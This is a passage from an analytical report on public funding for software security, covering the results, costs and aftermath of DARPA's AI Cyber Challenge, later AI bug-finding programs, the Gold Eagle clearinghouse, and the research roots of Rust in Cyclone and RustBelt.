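But the contest defined a vulnerability as a flaw that could cause a crash through one of the harnesses. A patch that rejected all names longer than eleven letters would stop every crash but still let a visitor with a nine-letter name become an administrator. The systems also depended on harnesses that someone else had written. The final included five challenges without harnesses, but the organisers did not score them.

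### The final scores

The scored round opened in late June 2025 and ran for around 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The 48 scored challenges came from 24 projects written in C and Java. The smallest project, an image library called libexif, had 16,000 lines of code, and the largest, the network analyser Wireshark, had 4.9 million. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training.

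Much of what is known about the final comes from Zhang and colleagues, who had the complete contest database and spoke to every finalist. Their group includes members of Team Atlanta and employees of a company that helped run the contest, so they had some reason to give a favourable account. But they are quite critical of the systems, including Team Atlanta's own.

| Team | Final score | Patches that scored | Spending |
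|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

No team used up its budget. The two teams that spent the most on language models came first and second, but spending doesn't explain the ranking well, since Fuzzing Brain spent more than twice as much as Theori overall and finished behind it.

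### How many flaws did the systems find?

At the award ceremony in August 2025, DARPA announced that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. The figures appear in program manager Carney's slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. After a review, DARPA corrected the number of planted flaws to 63, the number Zhang and colleagues also use. This correction alone raised the share of flaws found from 77% to 86% and the share patched from 61% to 68%.

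DARPA's announcement also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the systems identified, but it is 43 out of all 63 flaws. The 43 are 80% of the 54 that the systems found.

More importantly, these totals combine the work of seven systems. Trail of Bits, which placed second, found 28 flaws and patched 19. A maintainer who installed one system should not have expected it to find 86% of a project's flaws.

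In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%). The average time to produce a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes. The improvement was large, but the two rounds used different projects and rules, and the teams had newer models for the final.

The real flaws may be better evidence, because not even the organisers knew where they were. DARPA counted 18 flaws and 11 patches, though the maintainers of systemd, a Linux component, had independently found one of the 18. Zhang and colleagues count 25 flaws in ten projects, with patches for 12. Their study came out a year later and is probably more complete, though any count depends on when two crashes are treated as one flaw. Most of the flaws they list don't look very dangerous. The Java ones mainly made a program run out of memory or stack space, which lets an attacker crash it but not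 normally take control. Only two of the 25, in curl and Wireshark, are listed as buffer overflows.

### What did a patch cost?

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per "competition task". It compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But Carney's slides show that a task could be any successful input, patch, bundle or judgement of a report, so $152 is not the average cost of finding and fixing a flaw.

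The $152 figure is also hard to reproduce. The slides give total spending as $359,000, which at $152 each would mean about 2,360 successes. Excluding duplicates, Zhang and colleagues' figures imply only about 430 correct submissions, or roughly $830 each. DARPA may have counted duplicates, since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw.

Dividing all the spending by the 99 patches that scored gives a more useful figure of about $3,600 per patch. The figure is about $2,100 for Trail of Bits and $1,600 for Theori. These amounts cover the search for the flaw and all the failed attempts, so they compare well with the cost of skilled labour. However, they leave out the $2 million each team received for development and the time a maintainer would need to review the patches.

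### Why Team Atlanta won

Team Atlanta scored almost 80% more than Trail of Bits, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to stability. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, kept scoring in all seven phases of the round, while Trail of Bits and Theori started well but stalled after the third and fourth phases. Wireshark probably caused the stalls. Its 47 compiled harnesses took up about 21 gigabytes each, nearly a terabyte in total, and a system that managed its disks badly could crash when it tried to build them all. Lacrosse's central computer ran out of memory early on, and the system never recovered.

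Smaller mistakes also hurt teams' results. 42-b3yond-6ug earned more points than any team except Team Atlanta for inputs that triggered vulnerabilities, but it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code. Shellphish set its model budget incorrectly. Even Atlantis, Team Atlanta's system, silently failed on every challenge from POI, a Java library for office documents.

Accuracy decided second place. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits until the judges applied the accuracy factor, which lowered Theori's score by 16.3 points. Theori finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, and won $1.5 million less.

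Rewarding reliability was fair, since companies that use these systems need them to work every day. But the scores are a poor guide to which methods find the most flaws. The contest's records often don't show whether a team missed a flaw because its method was weak or because its system had already broken down.

### What ordinary tools could do

To separate the effects of the methods from those of the breakdowns, Zhang and colleagues tried simpler tools on the same 63 flaws in a laboratory. They ran ordinary fuzzing, without a language model, for up to six hours on each harness that could reach a planted flaw, and repeated this three times. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java programs often expect highly structured inputs, such as XML files, and usually reject randomly changed ones at once.

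An August 2025 version of Claude Code received, for each flaw, an input that triggered it and the resulting crash report. It correctly patched 33 flaws, for about $120 in model fees. A very simple agent that searched the code and wrote patches fixed 31, and between them the two agents fixed 36.

These conditions were much easier than the contest's. The fuzzer got only harnesses that could reach a flaw, the agents did not have to find anything, and nothing else was competing for the same computers. Even so, the study concludes that a system applying these basic methods reliably in the final would have finished in the top three.

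The finalists also found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, 15 of them in challenges about a recent code change. A language model can read the changed lines, predict what might go wrong and design an input to test the prediction. Two teams also had an older method for this job, fuzzers that aim at particular parts of a program, but these teams found no flaws in recent changes that every other team had missed.

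Some inputs had to follow a complicated format, such as a PDF file with an embedded form, and the models learned the format from the source code. Others had to pass through compression or URL encoding before they reached the flaw. But one flaw planted in curl required combining AES encryption with Base64, a way of writing data as text. No system found it, probably because small errors accumulate over several steps.

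The finalists patched 16 flaws that neither general agent could, but failed to patch nine that the agents had. Since the agents patched 36 in all, this puts the finalists at 43, which matches DARPA's total. Some of the nine failures had simple causes. For instance, Atlantis allowed 30 minutes for each flaw, and on one Wireshark challenge the build took up most of that time.

In shadowsocks, a tool for getting around internet censorship, one long function contained the same mistake five times. Three systems corrected every copy, including those they had never triggered. A human programmer would do this without thinking, but a tool that responds to one crash at a time could easily miss the other copies.

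### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues had experts review the patches that had passed every automatic check in the laboratory. The experts rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of the simpler agent's 57 (46%). One patch for libavif, an image library, prevented a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. When a program was stuck in an endless loop, the agents often limited the number of repetitions without fixing the cause, much like the eleven-letter limit in the visitor program.

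The better finalists made fewer such mistakes. Team Atlanta's error rate was 16% and Trail of Bits' was 21%, according to the study. Systems with low error rates tended to test a patch against several triggering inputs, fuzz the patched program or have a model criticise the patch. Shellphish submitted no wrong patches, but it submitted only 11 in total, so its strict filter may also have rejected correct ones.

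Hassnain found a similar problem in AI translations from C to Rust. If one patch in five is wrong, the patches are still useful suggestions for a maintainer who knows the program, but installing them automatically in a hospital or a power plant would be reckless. Public money for these tools would therefore have to cover human review or much better tests.

### How much of the progress came from the contest?

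The finalists' main achievement was to combine fuzzers, language models and tests into systems that could work on large, real programs for days without human help. Finalists in DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge had worked on programs written for the contest. This was progress, but much of it came from work outside the AI Cyber Challenge, since fuzzing was an established method and AI companies were building stronger models for other reasons.

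It's unclear how much of the rise from 37% to 86% between semifinal and final came from the teams' own work, because several of the models they used most in the final, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, had come out since the semifinal. Nobody ran the semifinal systems on the final's challenges with the new models, which would have helped to separate the teams' contribution from that of the models. The laboratory results suggest that general tools account for a good deal of the improvement. By August 2025, any programmer could pay for an agent that patched about half of the planted flaws, provided someone supplied the inputs that triggered them.

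The scores are out of date because they reflect models from mid-2025, and companies have since used much stronger ones to look for flaws in real software. The engineering problems may last longer, because a system with a better model would still need, for example, enough disk space to build Wireshark.

Like TRACTOR, the contest produced a public set of tests. The AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* contains all seven systems, the challenges and the scoring software, so researchers can test newer tools on the same flaws. These tests will become less informative over time, though. The organisers wrote new flaws so that models could not have memorised them, but the answers are now public and future models may learn them in training.

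## Who took up AI bug-finding after the challenge ended?

The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge had to publish their systems if they accepted prize money, but for months few outsiders could run them. The teams used their own systems to find about a hundred flaws in real open-source software by mid-2026. AI companies with stronger models reported far more. Finding flaws then became so easy that the people who check and fix them fell behind. The US government responded in July 2026 with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of flaws, but no count of what it has fixed seems to have appeared by early December.

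### Why the public code was hard to reuse

*OSS-CRS*, by Chin, Kim and colleagues (March 2026), examined the code of all seven systems and found them "largely unusable outside their original teams" more than half a year after the final.

One obstacle to adoption was the systems' dependence on the cloud. The teams had written them for the contest's own setup on Microsoft's Azure service, and that setup closed after the final. Atlantis, the winner, needs more than 20 Azure machines and 42 terabytes of storage. It also calls Azure's software to add machines while it runs, so a user can't simply copy it to another computer.

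Each of the seven teams had also built its own version of the same supporting software. Every system needs a way to test patches and limit spending on language models, since a run without a limit can cost more than $1,000 an hour. Five teams chose the same program for passing requests to the models, but each wrote its own budget controls. Whenever an AI company changes how its service works, each team has to repair its own software.

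Finally, nobody could separate the systems into reusable parts. To combine Atlantis's fuzzer with Trail of Bits' patching component, a researcher would have had to rewrite one of them inside the other system.

The verdict on all seven systems seems a little harsh. Chin and colleagues themselves count three teams that had released standalone versions since the contest, and a fourth that had published a guide to running its system locally. Team Atlanta led the work on the proposed remedy, so it had some reason to stress the problem. Still, the contest had rewarded systems for surviving six days in one particular cloud, so the teams had little reason to prepare them for anything else.

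### OSS-CRS

The remedy is a free framework, also called OSS-CRS, that supplies the shared services so each team can focus on finding and fixing flaws. A user writes one file that lists which systems to run and how much memory, processor time and model budget each may use. Three commands then set up the systems, compile the target program and start the search. The systems can exchange results as they run, so one system's fuzzer can supply crashes to another's patching agent.

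The framework accepts any project in the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service, which covers more than 1,000 open-source projects. This saves a good deal of work on those projects, but someone has to write harnesses and build instructions for any others, and the most poorly maintained software is the least likely to have them.

Chin and colleagues moved Atlantis to the framework and ran it on eight projects. It found ten previously unreported bugs, including three of high severity.

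### What the finalists found later

OpenSSF, the industry group that also wrote a framework for memory safety, now hosts OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain, the system from *All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain*, and has accepted a third tool. In its special interest group for cyber reasoning systems, the former rivals compare what they have found and how maintainers reacted. DARPA kept paying too. Jeff Diecks, who leads OpenSSF's work on the contest, said on the group's podcast, *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), that teams can earn more by showing that their systems work on real projects.

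The counts below come from Woeste's *Hack to the Future* and date from about May 2026. Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranged for the contest's real finds to be checked.

| Team | Flaws found since the contest | Confirmed by maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta, with OSS-CRS | 25 in 16 projects | 17 | 9 |
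| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22, including 12 in the Linux kernel and related parts | Not given | Not given |

Maintainers had confirmed about two-thirds of the 87 flaws in the first two rows, and just over half had fixes. These confirmations are better evidence than the contest scores because the maintainers had no stake in the contest. The flaws were also in important software, including PHP, which runs many websites, and CUPS, the usual printing system on Linux. However, all three rows describe teams running their own systems. They don't show that a maintainer or a hospital could install one and get similar results, so the finalists' tools are still closer to pilots than to products on the scale from the first section.

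The real flaws from the contest itself needed a lot of human work. OSTIF hired the security company Ada Logics to reproduce each one before anyone contacted a maintainer. Its engineers confirmed all 27 candidates (Zhang and colleagues counted 25), but some of them didn't matter to the projects. The developers of Apache POI, the Java library for office documents, warn users to expect any type of exception (an error that interrupts a program), so they don't treat exceptions as security flaws. OSS-Fuzz had already found another of the 27, which the affected project had not yet fixed.

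Some projects fixed their flaws before the reports arrived. Woeste thinks this was probably because the teams had already given those projects the contest's harnesses, which found the same flaws. A harness may be more useful to a project than a single report, since it keeps testing the code after the team has left.

### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google provides the clearest link between the contest and a company's own tool. During the 2024 semifinal, Team Atlanta's system found a flaw in SQLite, a database in most phones and browsers. That November, Google's researchers wrote that this discovery had inspired them to try their own AI agent, Big Sleep, on SQLite. Big Sleep found a more serious memory error, which SQLite's developers fixed the day it was reported to them, before the faulty code reached an official release. Google had begun the research behind Big Sleep before the semifinal,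 so the contest influenced where Google looked for bugs more than its decision to build the tool. In October 2025, Google introduced CodeMender, an agent that writes patches, and said it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months.

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing the model's hacking abilities. By early June the program had found more than 10,000 high-severity flaws in partners' code, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026).

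That is roughly 90 times as many flaws as the three contest teams had reported at about the same time. The comparison is uneven, because Glasswing's partners were searching their own code and could use a much stronger model. The 10,000 also includes every flaw found, whether or not the partners had fixed it.

In June, OpenAI announced "Patch the Planet", an initiative to fix flaws in open-source software. WIRED's *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs* describes the initiative and an improved version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model that only approved users could access. OpenAI also offered governments and other institutions more access to its security models.

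In August Anthropic made Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, available in Claude Security. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it also announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. That one company's fund was larger than the total prizes DARPA and its partners had given out over the whole AI Cyber Challenge, which Woeste puts at $30.5 million.

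On 8 October 2026, Anthropic launched a program to help secure critical infrastructure, such as power and water. *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) lists partners including the security companies CrowdStrike and Dragos and the industrial manufacturer Rockwell Automation. The partners will combine their knowledge of the equipment with Anthropic's models and engineers, starting with a small group of providers. Anthropic says it has also offered models and technical help to more than half of the US states. It acknowledges that infrastructure is hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix".

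On the same day, Anthropic opened a free scanning service for open-source projects. Each report contains a demonstration of the flaw, an explanation and possible patches. Some maintainers had asked for everything the model found, including findings no human had reviewed, so these reports arrive faster but may contain mistakes. That could suit a large project with its own security team. For a project with one volunteer, it probably matters more that the service is opt-in.

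Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the contest, so they saw up close what the finalists built, but that is weak evidence that the contest led to their later programs. Both companies also worried that attackers would get the same abilities first, and both had products to sell.

### When fixing becomes the slow part

curl, the data-transfer program, ended its bug bounty after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers with unconfirmed findings, as Chin and colleagues recount. FFmpeg, a widely used video library, had a different complaint. Google had reported real bugs to it without supplying patches, and the maintainers called these reports "CVE slop". A correct report can still be a burden when a volunteer has to write the fix.

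False reports have since become a smaller part of the problem. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive in August 2026 that the concern about validation was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Stenberg's count of confirmed vulnerabilities in curl supports his view. Anthropic has acknowledged that the bottleneck in Glasswing is now disclosure, verification and patching (ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*).

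Better reports only partly help. Suppose, for example, that a maintainer has ten hours a week for security, and that checking a report takes one hour, writing a fix takes four, and reviewing a correct patch from someone else takes one.

| Reports in a week | Checking | Fixing | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 real | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 real and 5 false | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 5 real, after someone removes the false ones | 5 | 20 | 25 |
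| 5 real with correct patches, and 5 false | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 real with correct patches | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The maintainer can keep up only if someone both removes every false report, which saves five hours, and adds a correct patch to each real one, which saves fifteen.

As in the contest, some AI-written patches pass every automatic check but are still wrong. OSS-CRS's developers reviewed 630 patches by hand and found that 20% to 40% had this problem, Diecks reports in OpenSSF's announcement that it was taking in the framework. If one of the five patches in the example is wrong and the maintainer notices, the week's work rises from 10 hours to 14. If the maintainer doesn't notice, users get a faulty fix. The developers also found that choosing the most promising patch from several systems worked at least as well as using the best single system.

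The finalists also had to learn how to approach maintainers. Some projects felt it was too aggressive for a team's first contact to be an AI-written patch submitted directly as a proposed change. The group at OpenSSF suggested first opening a discussion to explain what the system found and how, with the patch attached for the maintainer to consider. CUPS's maintainers were grateful for the patches and the new harnesses, according to OpenSSF.

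Delays matter more now because attackers also have AI. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they can turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. The security company Mandiant estimated in March 2026 that patches arrived an average of seven days after the attacks. Users then have to install a patch before it protects them. A water plant with a custom-built control system may be unable to do so, and may have to reduce the risk in some other way.

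### Gold Eagle

President Trump ordered the creation of an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The administration launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. The Treasury Department houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Companies take part voluntarily. The order directs the clearinghouse to prevent several organisations from scanning the same software, confirm that reported flaws are real, and get patches to the people who need them.

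Gold Eagle works inside an existing system called VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs and CISA uses to coordinate the disclosure of flaws. Officials have published few details, but a report should pass through it roughly like this:

1. A company, researcher or agency submits a flaw through VINCE.
2. Automated tools, including AI, check the report, merge it with duplicates and rank it by urgency.
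3. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center receive the most important reports and decide whether to coordinate disclosure with the software's owner.
4. The owner prepares a patch. A senior official told reporters that engineers from industry and government would help to fix flaws.
5. The clearinghouse sends the fix, or advice on reducing the risk, to federal agencies and infrastructure operators.

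*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that people with an ordinary report should keep using VINCE. Gold Eagle is meant for the large volumes of reports that AI produces.

The government also depends on private models for this work. The official said Gold Eagle would use closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws. A month earlier, the same administration had forced Anthropic to take its Mythos models offline because of security concerns, and it relaxed the order some weeks later.

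### What experts doubt

Cybersecurity Dive asked several specialists about Gold Eagle a month after its launch. Katie Moussouris, who runs the vulnerability disclosure company Luta Security, thought a well-run clearinghouse could turn "AI noise into defensive signal". But she said the CERT Coordination Center lacked the money for enough analysts. Without more analysts, reports could wait for weeks or months. This seems the most serious objection, because Gold Eagle would then move the queue from maintainers to the government without shortening it.

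Moussouris also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws is an obvious target for foreign governments and criminals, who could steal in one break-in what they would otherwise have to collect from more than a thousand projects. She doubted that Treasury should lead, since researchers and vendors have worked with CERT and CISA for decades. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which gives Treasury some reason to be involved, but that experience is in defending banks, not in coordinating repairs across the software industry.

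Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, saw no need for Gold Eagle, saying the private sector was doing a great job and the government should rebuild CISA. Companies and foundations had started several similar efforts within a few months: Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation, and Athena from Chainguard. These may overlap with Gold Eagle, though Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, hoped they could work together. He expected people to go to the government only when a flaw needed national coordination, and thought the government had an important role in telling operators what to do about a flaw. Intelligence agencies may know which industries foreign hackers are preparing to attack, which a private clearinghouse usually would not know.

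Companies may also hesitate to share details of flaws that have no fix yet. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief now at Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research that there was little detail about how the law would protect companies that shared them. The main protection was a 2015 law on sharing threat information, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. At the launch, the senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal.

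In its launch statement, the White House (2026) described coordination at "a speed and scale never seen before" and said Gold Eagle was already taking in reports, but gave no numbers. Moussouris had urged officials to record a baseline, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". CISA's memory-safety roadmaps had already been hard to judge because there was no count. Useful figures for Gold Eagle would be how many flaws it has confirmed, how long each took to fix and how many operators installed the patch.

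Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who presented Gold Eagle to the press, was no longer in the job by late November. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, was filling in for him and that senators from both parties opposed the nominee to lead CISA. After buyouts and layoffs early in Trump's second term, CISA had about 400 candidates in its hiring process and planned to hire at least 600 more people. More staff could help with some of the problems Stamos and Moussouris described, but new employees will need time to rebuild relationships with companies.

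At the state level, California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program in August 2026 to find flaws, strengthen networks and respond to attacks across state systems and critical infrastructure.

### The August letter

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Mastercard and Visa, called for a "global surge" in cyber defence (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*). They argued that defenders had a short time to use AI to fix old weaknesses before AI-enabled attacks became much more common. The number of signers later passed 150.

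The signers asked governments to coordinate across borders, penalize attackers and pay to protect essential services that lack staff or money. They asked AI companies to provide model access, funding, training and support. Many signers sell AI or security products, so some of the public money would go to them. But the request to fund protection for essential services is reasonable, since a small water company can't afford the help that a bank can buy.

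The letter also lists problems that a better bug-finder would not solve, including weak authentication, excessive permissions and uninstalled patches. For example, a town's water company could know about every flaw in its software and still have nobody to install the fixes.

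## How much of the change was due to governments?

Governments probably made the most difference where no company would have paid for the first version, as with CHERI's prototype chip. They made the least difference to Google's and Microsoft's use of Rust, which began before any official advice. In several other cases, public money shaped the people and ideas behind a product, but nobody has shown that it led a company to sell the product.

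The table compares the main programs, along with two research projects behind Rust: Cyclone, an experimental safe version of C, and RustBelt, a set of proofs about Rust. The years run from the first public funding to the first product, and some starting dates are approximate. The last column contains judgements, with the confidence in each.

| Case | Means | Public money | Years to first product | Stage at end of 2026 | Nearest private alternative | Best guess without it |
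|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | Grades, purchasing rule | No total published | About 12 | C2 features usual practice; top grades abandoned | Vendors' own access controls | C2 features arrive anyway, perhaps later (medium) |
| Ada | Purchasing rule | $10 million a year for support in the 1990s; no total | About 8 | Shipped in products, mainly defence and aviation | C and C++ | Many military languages for longer, then C and C++ (medium) |
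| SELinux | Free code | $1.2 million in 2001, plus earlier research | Over 10 | Usual practice on Android | Android's app sandbox | Another way to confine programs, perhaps weaker (low) |
| Cyclone and RustBelt | Research grants | €2 million for RustBelt; no total for Cyclone | 14, from Cyclone to Rust 1.0 | Ideas shipped in Rust | Microsoft's Midori | A safe systems language, but later or less strict (low) |
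| HACMS | Research contracts | No total published | 12 to NIO's cars, but the link is unclear | seL4 shipped in a few products; weapons still in pilots | Amazon's model checking | seL4 exists but nobody tests it on a helicopter (high) |
| CHERI | Research contracts, prototype | £91 million from Britain; US total unpublished | 14 to a design for sale, 16 to a chip | Piloted; first chips made | Memory tagging | No full-size prototype and probably no product (high) |
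| Memory-safety advice | Advice | No total published | None; Rust was already in products | Rust shipped in products | Google's and Microsoft's own plans | No change at the largest firms (high); slightly slower elsewhere (low) |
| TRACTOR | Research contracts, public tests | $5 million for one of six teams | No product yet | Demonstrated | Google's giflib rewrite | Similar translators but worse public tests (medium) |
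| AI Cyber Challenge | Prizes | $29.5 million in prizes (Woeste puts it at $30.5 million) | 3, to a limited preview at Microsoft | Piloted | Google's Big Sleep | AI bug-finding arrives at about the same time (medium) |

Most of these technologies took eight to sixteen years to reach a product. The AI Cyber Challenge was much faster, mainly because fuzzers and language models already existed and the teams had to combine them.

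### What the order of events can rule out

An action cannot cause something that happened before it, so dates can rule out some claims of influence. Android's memory errors were already falling when the NSA published its first paper. RustBelt also came too late to explain why Rust exists. Its five-year European grant began in April 2016, eleven months after Rust 1.0, according to Dreyer, who led the project at Germany's Max Planck Institute for Software Systems.

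Cyclone passes this test because its developers began in 2001, five years before Graydon Hoare started Rust. But much other research also came before Rust, and timing alone does not show influence. Dates can also hide a real effect if companies act before a rule applies because they expect it. A manufacturer that switches to Rust in 2026 may be preparing for the EU's main cybersecurity duties, which begin in December 2027.

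### How far to trust adopters' statements

Google Project Zero (2024), Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, credited Team Atlanta's discovery in SQLite with inspiring its own test of SQLite. The claim is credible because it is specific and Google had no obvious reason to flatter another team.

Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta and now runs a security research lab at Microsoft, makes a much broader claim. In Microsoft's *From research to reality*, he says that everything his team has done at the company was "influenced by AIxCC", as the contest is known. Team Atlanta won the contest, so he has some reason to stress its importance, but other evidence supports him.

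A company's silence about government funding is harder to interpret, because companies may use publicly funded work, such as Cyclone, without mentioning or knowing who paid for it. The Potomac Institute's *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, a study of what happens to the agency's research, lists "neglect to credit sponsorship" among the factors affecting whether technology reaches users.

### Cyclone, a language with almost no users

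Cyclone tried to make C safe while keeping it familiar. Consider this fragment of C, in which the inner braces mark a block with its own temporary memory:

```c
int *latest;
{
    int visits = 1;
    latest = &visits;
}
*latest = 2;
```

The program may reuse the memory for `visits` after the inner block ends, but `latest` still points to it. The last line could therefore overwrite something else. A C compiler normally accepts this code.

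Cyclone divides memory into regions, and the program frees each region all at once. Every pointer's type includes the region it points into, which the compiler can usually infer. Here `latest` would need a type that includes the inner block's region, but that region does not exist outside the block, so the compiler rejects the program. Rust catches the same mistake by tracking how long each reference stays valid.

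Grossman, Morrisett and colleagues (2002) report in *Region-Based Memory Management in Cyclone* that moving old C programs to Cyclone required changing about 8% of the code. The network programs they tested ran as fast as in C, while those that did more calculation took up to three times as long. Changing 8% is far less work than a complete rewrite, but several times what CHERI needed even for an operating system.

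Almost nobody used Cyclone, and its developers moved on after releasing version 1.0 in 2006. But Rust's *Influences*, a page in the language's official reference, lists Cyclone and an older research system called ML Kit as sources of its region-based memory management. In *10 Years of Stable Rust*, Hoare (2025) says that Rust's safe memory model "derives directly" from decades of academic research and projects like Cyclone.

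American military money helped to develop ideas in Cyclone that reached Android and Linux through Rust. Grossman and colleagues acknowledge grants from the US National Science Foundation and the research offices of the Air Force and Navy, as well as the private Sloan Foundation. Hoare describes Cyclone as the work of AT&T and Cornell University and does not mention a government.

It is hard to judge how much would have changed without those grants. *Rust with Pointer Lifetimes*, an early proposal to add regions to Rust, credits other researchers for related ideas, including a system for the language Scala. Rust's designers could probably have developed something similar without Cyclone, though it might have taken longer. Goodwin's *The Fascinating Influence of Cyclone* traces the connections in detail but warns against a "simplistic understanding of cause and effect".

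Public research gave Rust's designers ideas to start from, but Mozilla's money mattered more to Rust's survival. Mozilla paid to turn those ideas into a language that other companies could use. Hoare calls its investment, which lasted from 2009 to 2020, "very improbable", and says dozens of engineers worked on Rust and a browser engine written in it. At $200,000 a year each, two dozen engineers would have cost $48 million over ten years.

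### What RustBelt added after Rust's release

When Rust 1.0 came out, nobody had proved that its safety rules worked. Proving it was difficult because Rust's standard libraries contained unsafe code, which the compiler cannot fully check.

*Logical Foundations for the Future of Safe Systems Programming*, the project's final report, published on the EU's research website CORDIS, describes how the RustBelt team dealt with this. The researchers defined a small language with Rust's central features and gave a machine-checked proof that its rules prevent memory errors. They then proved that several widely used libraries keep this guarantee despite the unsafe code inside them. The proof covers a model of Rust, so a bug in the real compiler could still break the guarantee.

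The team also wrote rules, called Stacked Borrows, for when unsafe code may use a pointer without violating the compiler's assumptions. By 2021 Rust's developers were working them into the language specification. Hoare lists the lack of any such rules as a serious gap in Rust 1.0. He credits RustBelt with helping to fill it, along with Miri, a tool that runs Rust programs and reports illegal memory use.

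Miri now helps test Rust's standard library. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that a contest to prove the library correct had found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities. The foundation takes this as evidence that the existing tests work well. That conclusion needs qualifying, because Microsoft researchers did find memory errors in Rust's core and standard libraries.

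RustBelt also influenced C. While studying how Rust programs do several things at once, the researchers found a flaw in the rules Rust had inherited from C and C++, and their fix became part of the language standard. Judging the grant by the number of Rust users would miss this effect.

There is much less evidence that RustBelt persuaded companies to choose Rust. Google's published case for the language rests on falling bug counts and faster reviews. The proofs may have reassured some engineers, but RustBelt's clearest effect was to improve a language that was already spreading.

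### The AI Cyber Challenge winners at Microsoft

Publicly funded knowledge often reaches companies when they hire people who have it. After Team Atlanta won the AI Cyber Challenge, Kim and several teammates joined Microsoft together. They built MDASH, a system of more than 100 AI agents that look for different types of flaw. Other agents debate whether each finding is real, and the system then removes duplicates and tries to build an input that triggers each remaining flaw.

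The contest's best-documented influence on a company's tool is on Microsoft's MDASH. Microsoft says in *Defense at AI speed* (2026) that it built the system around lessons from Team Atlanta's work. The contest had required every finalist to trigger flaws and recognise duplicates, so MDASH's design is also evidence of the influence, as are the careers and Kim's own statement. The system helped researchers find 16 vulnerabilities in Windows networking and login software, four of them critical. It also rediscovered 96% of 28 older flaws in one Windows component.

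In May 2026 MDASH was in a limited preview for customers. Kim later said that any Microsoft employee could run it and that Windows developers were adding it to their routine pre-release checks. For months, outsiders could hardly run the finalists' published code. The knowledge seems to have reached regular use more through the people who wrote that code than through the code itself.

The contest was only partly responsible for MDASH. Kim had worked on automated security for his whole career, and many of his teammates were his current or former students at Georgia Tech. Microsoft might have hired them anyway, though winning a famous contest surely helped. Kim says that a general reasoning model, without the specialised agents, finds more than half of the bugs, mostly the shallower ones. Any competent team could have used a strong model to look for bugs in Windows in 2026.

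MPI-SWS's *ERC Project "RustBelt"*, the project's page at Dreyer's institute, lists Aaron Turon, who later managed Rust at Mozilla, among the group's former researchers. He had published with the group by 2014, before the grant began, so his case is better evidence for the value of funding a research group for a long time than for the value of this particular grant.

CHERI's history is easier to trace, through David Chisnall's move from Microsoft to SCI Semiconductor. SCI Semiconductor (2025) says it maintains CHERIoT, the small version of CHERI in its chips, with Microsoft and Google. Microsoft and Google therefore contribute to CHERI, although neither sells a phone or server that contains it.

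### Private projects with the same aims

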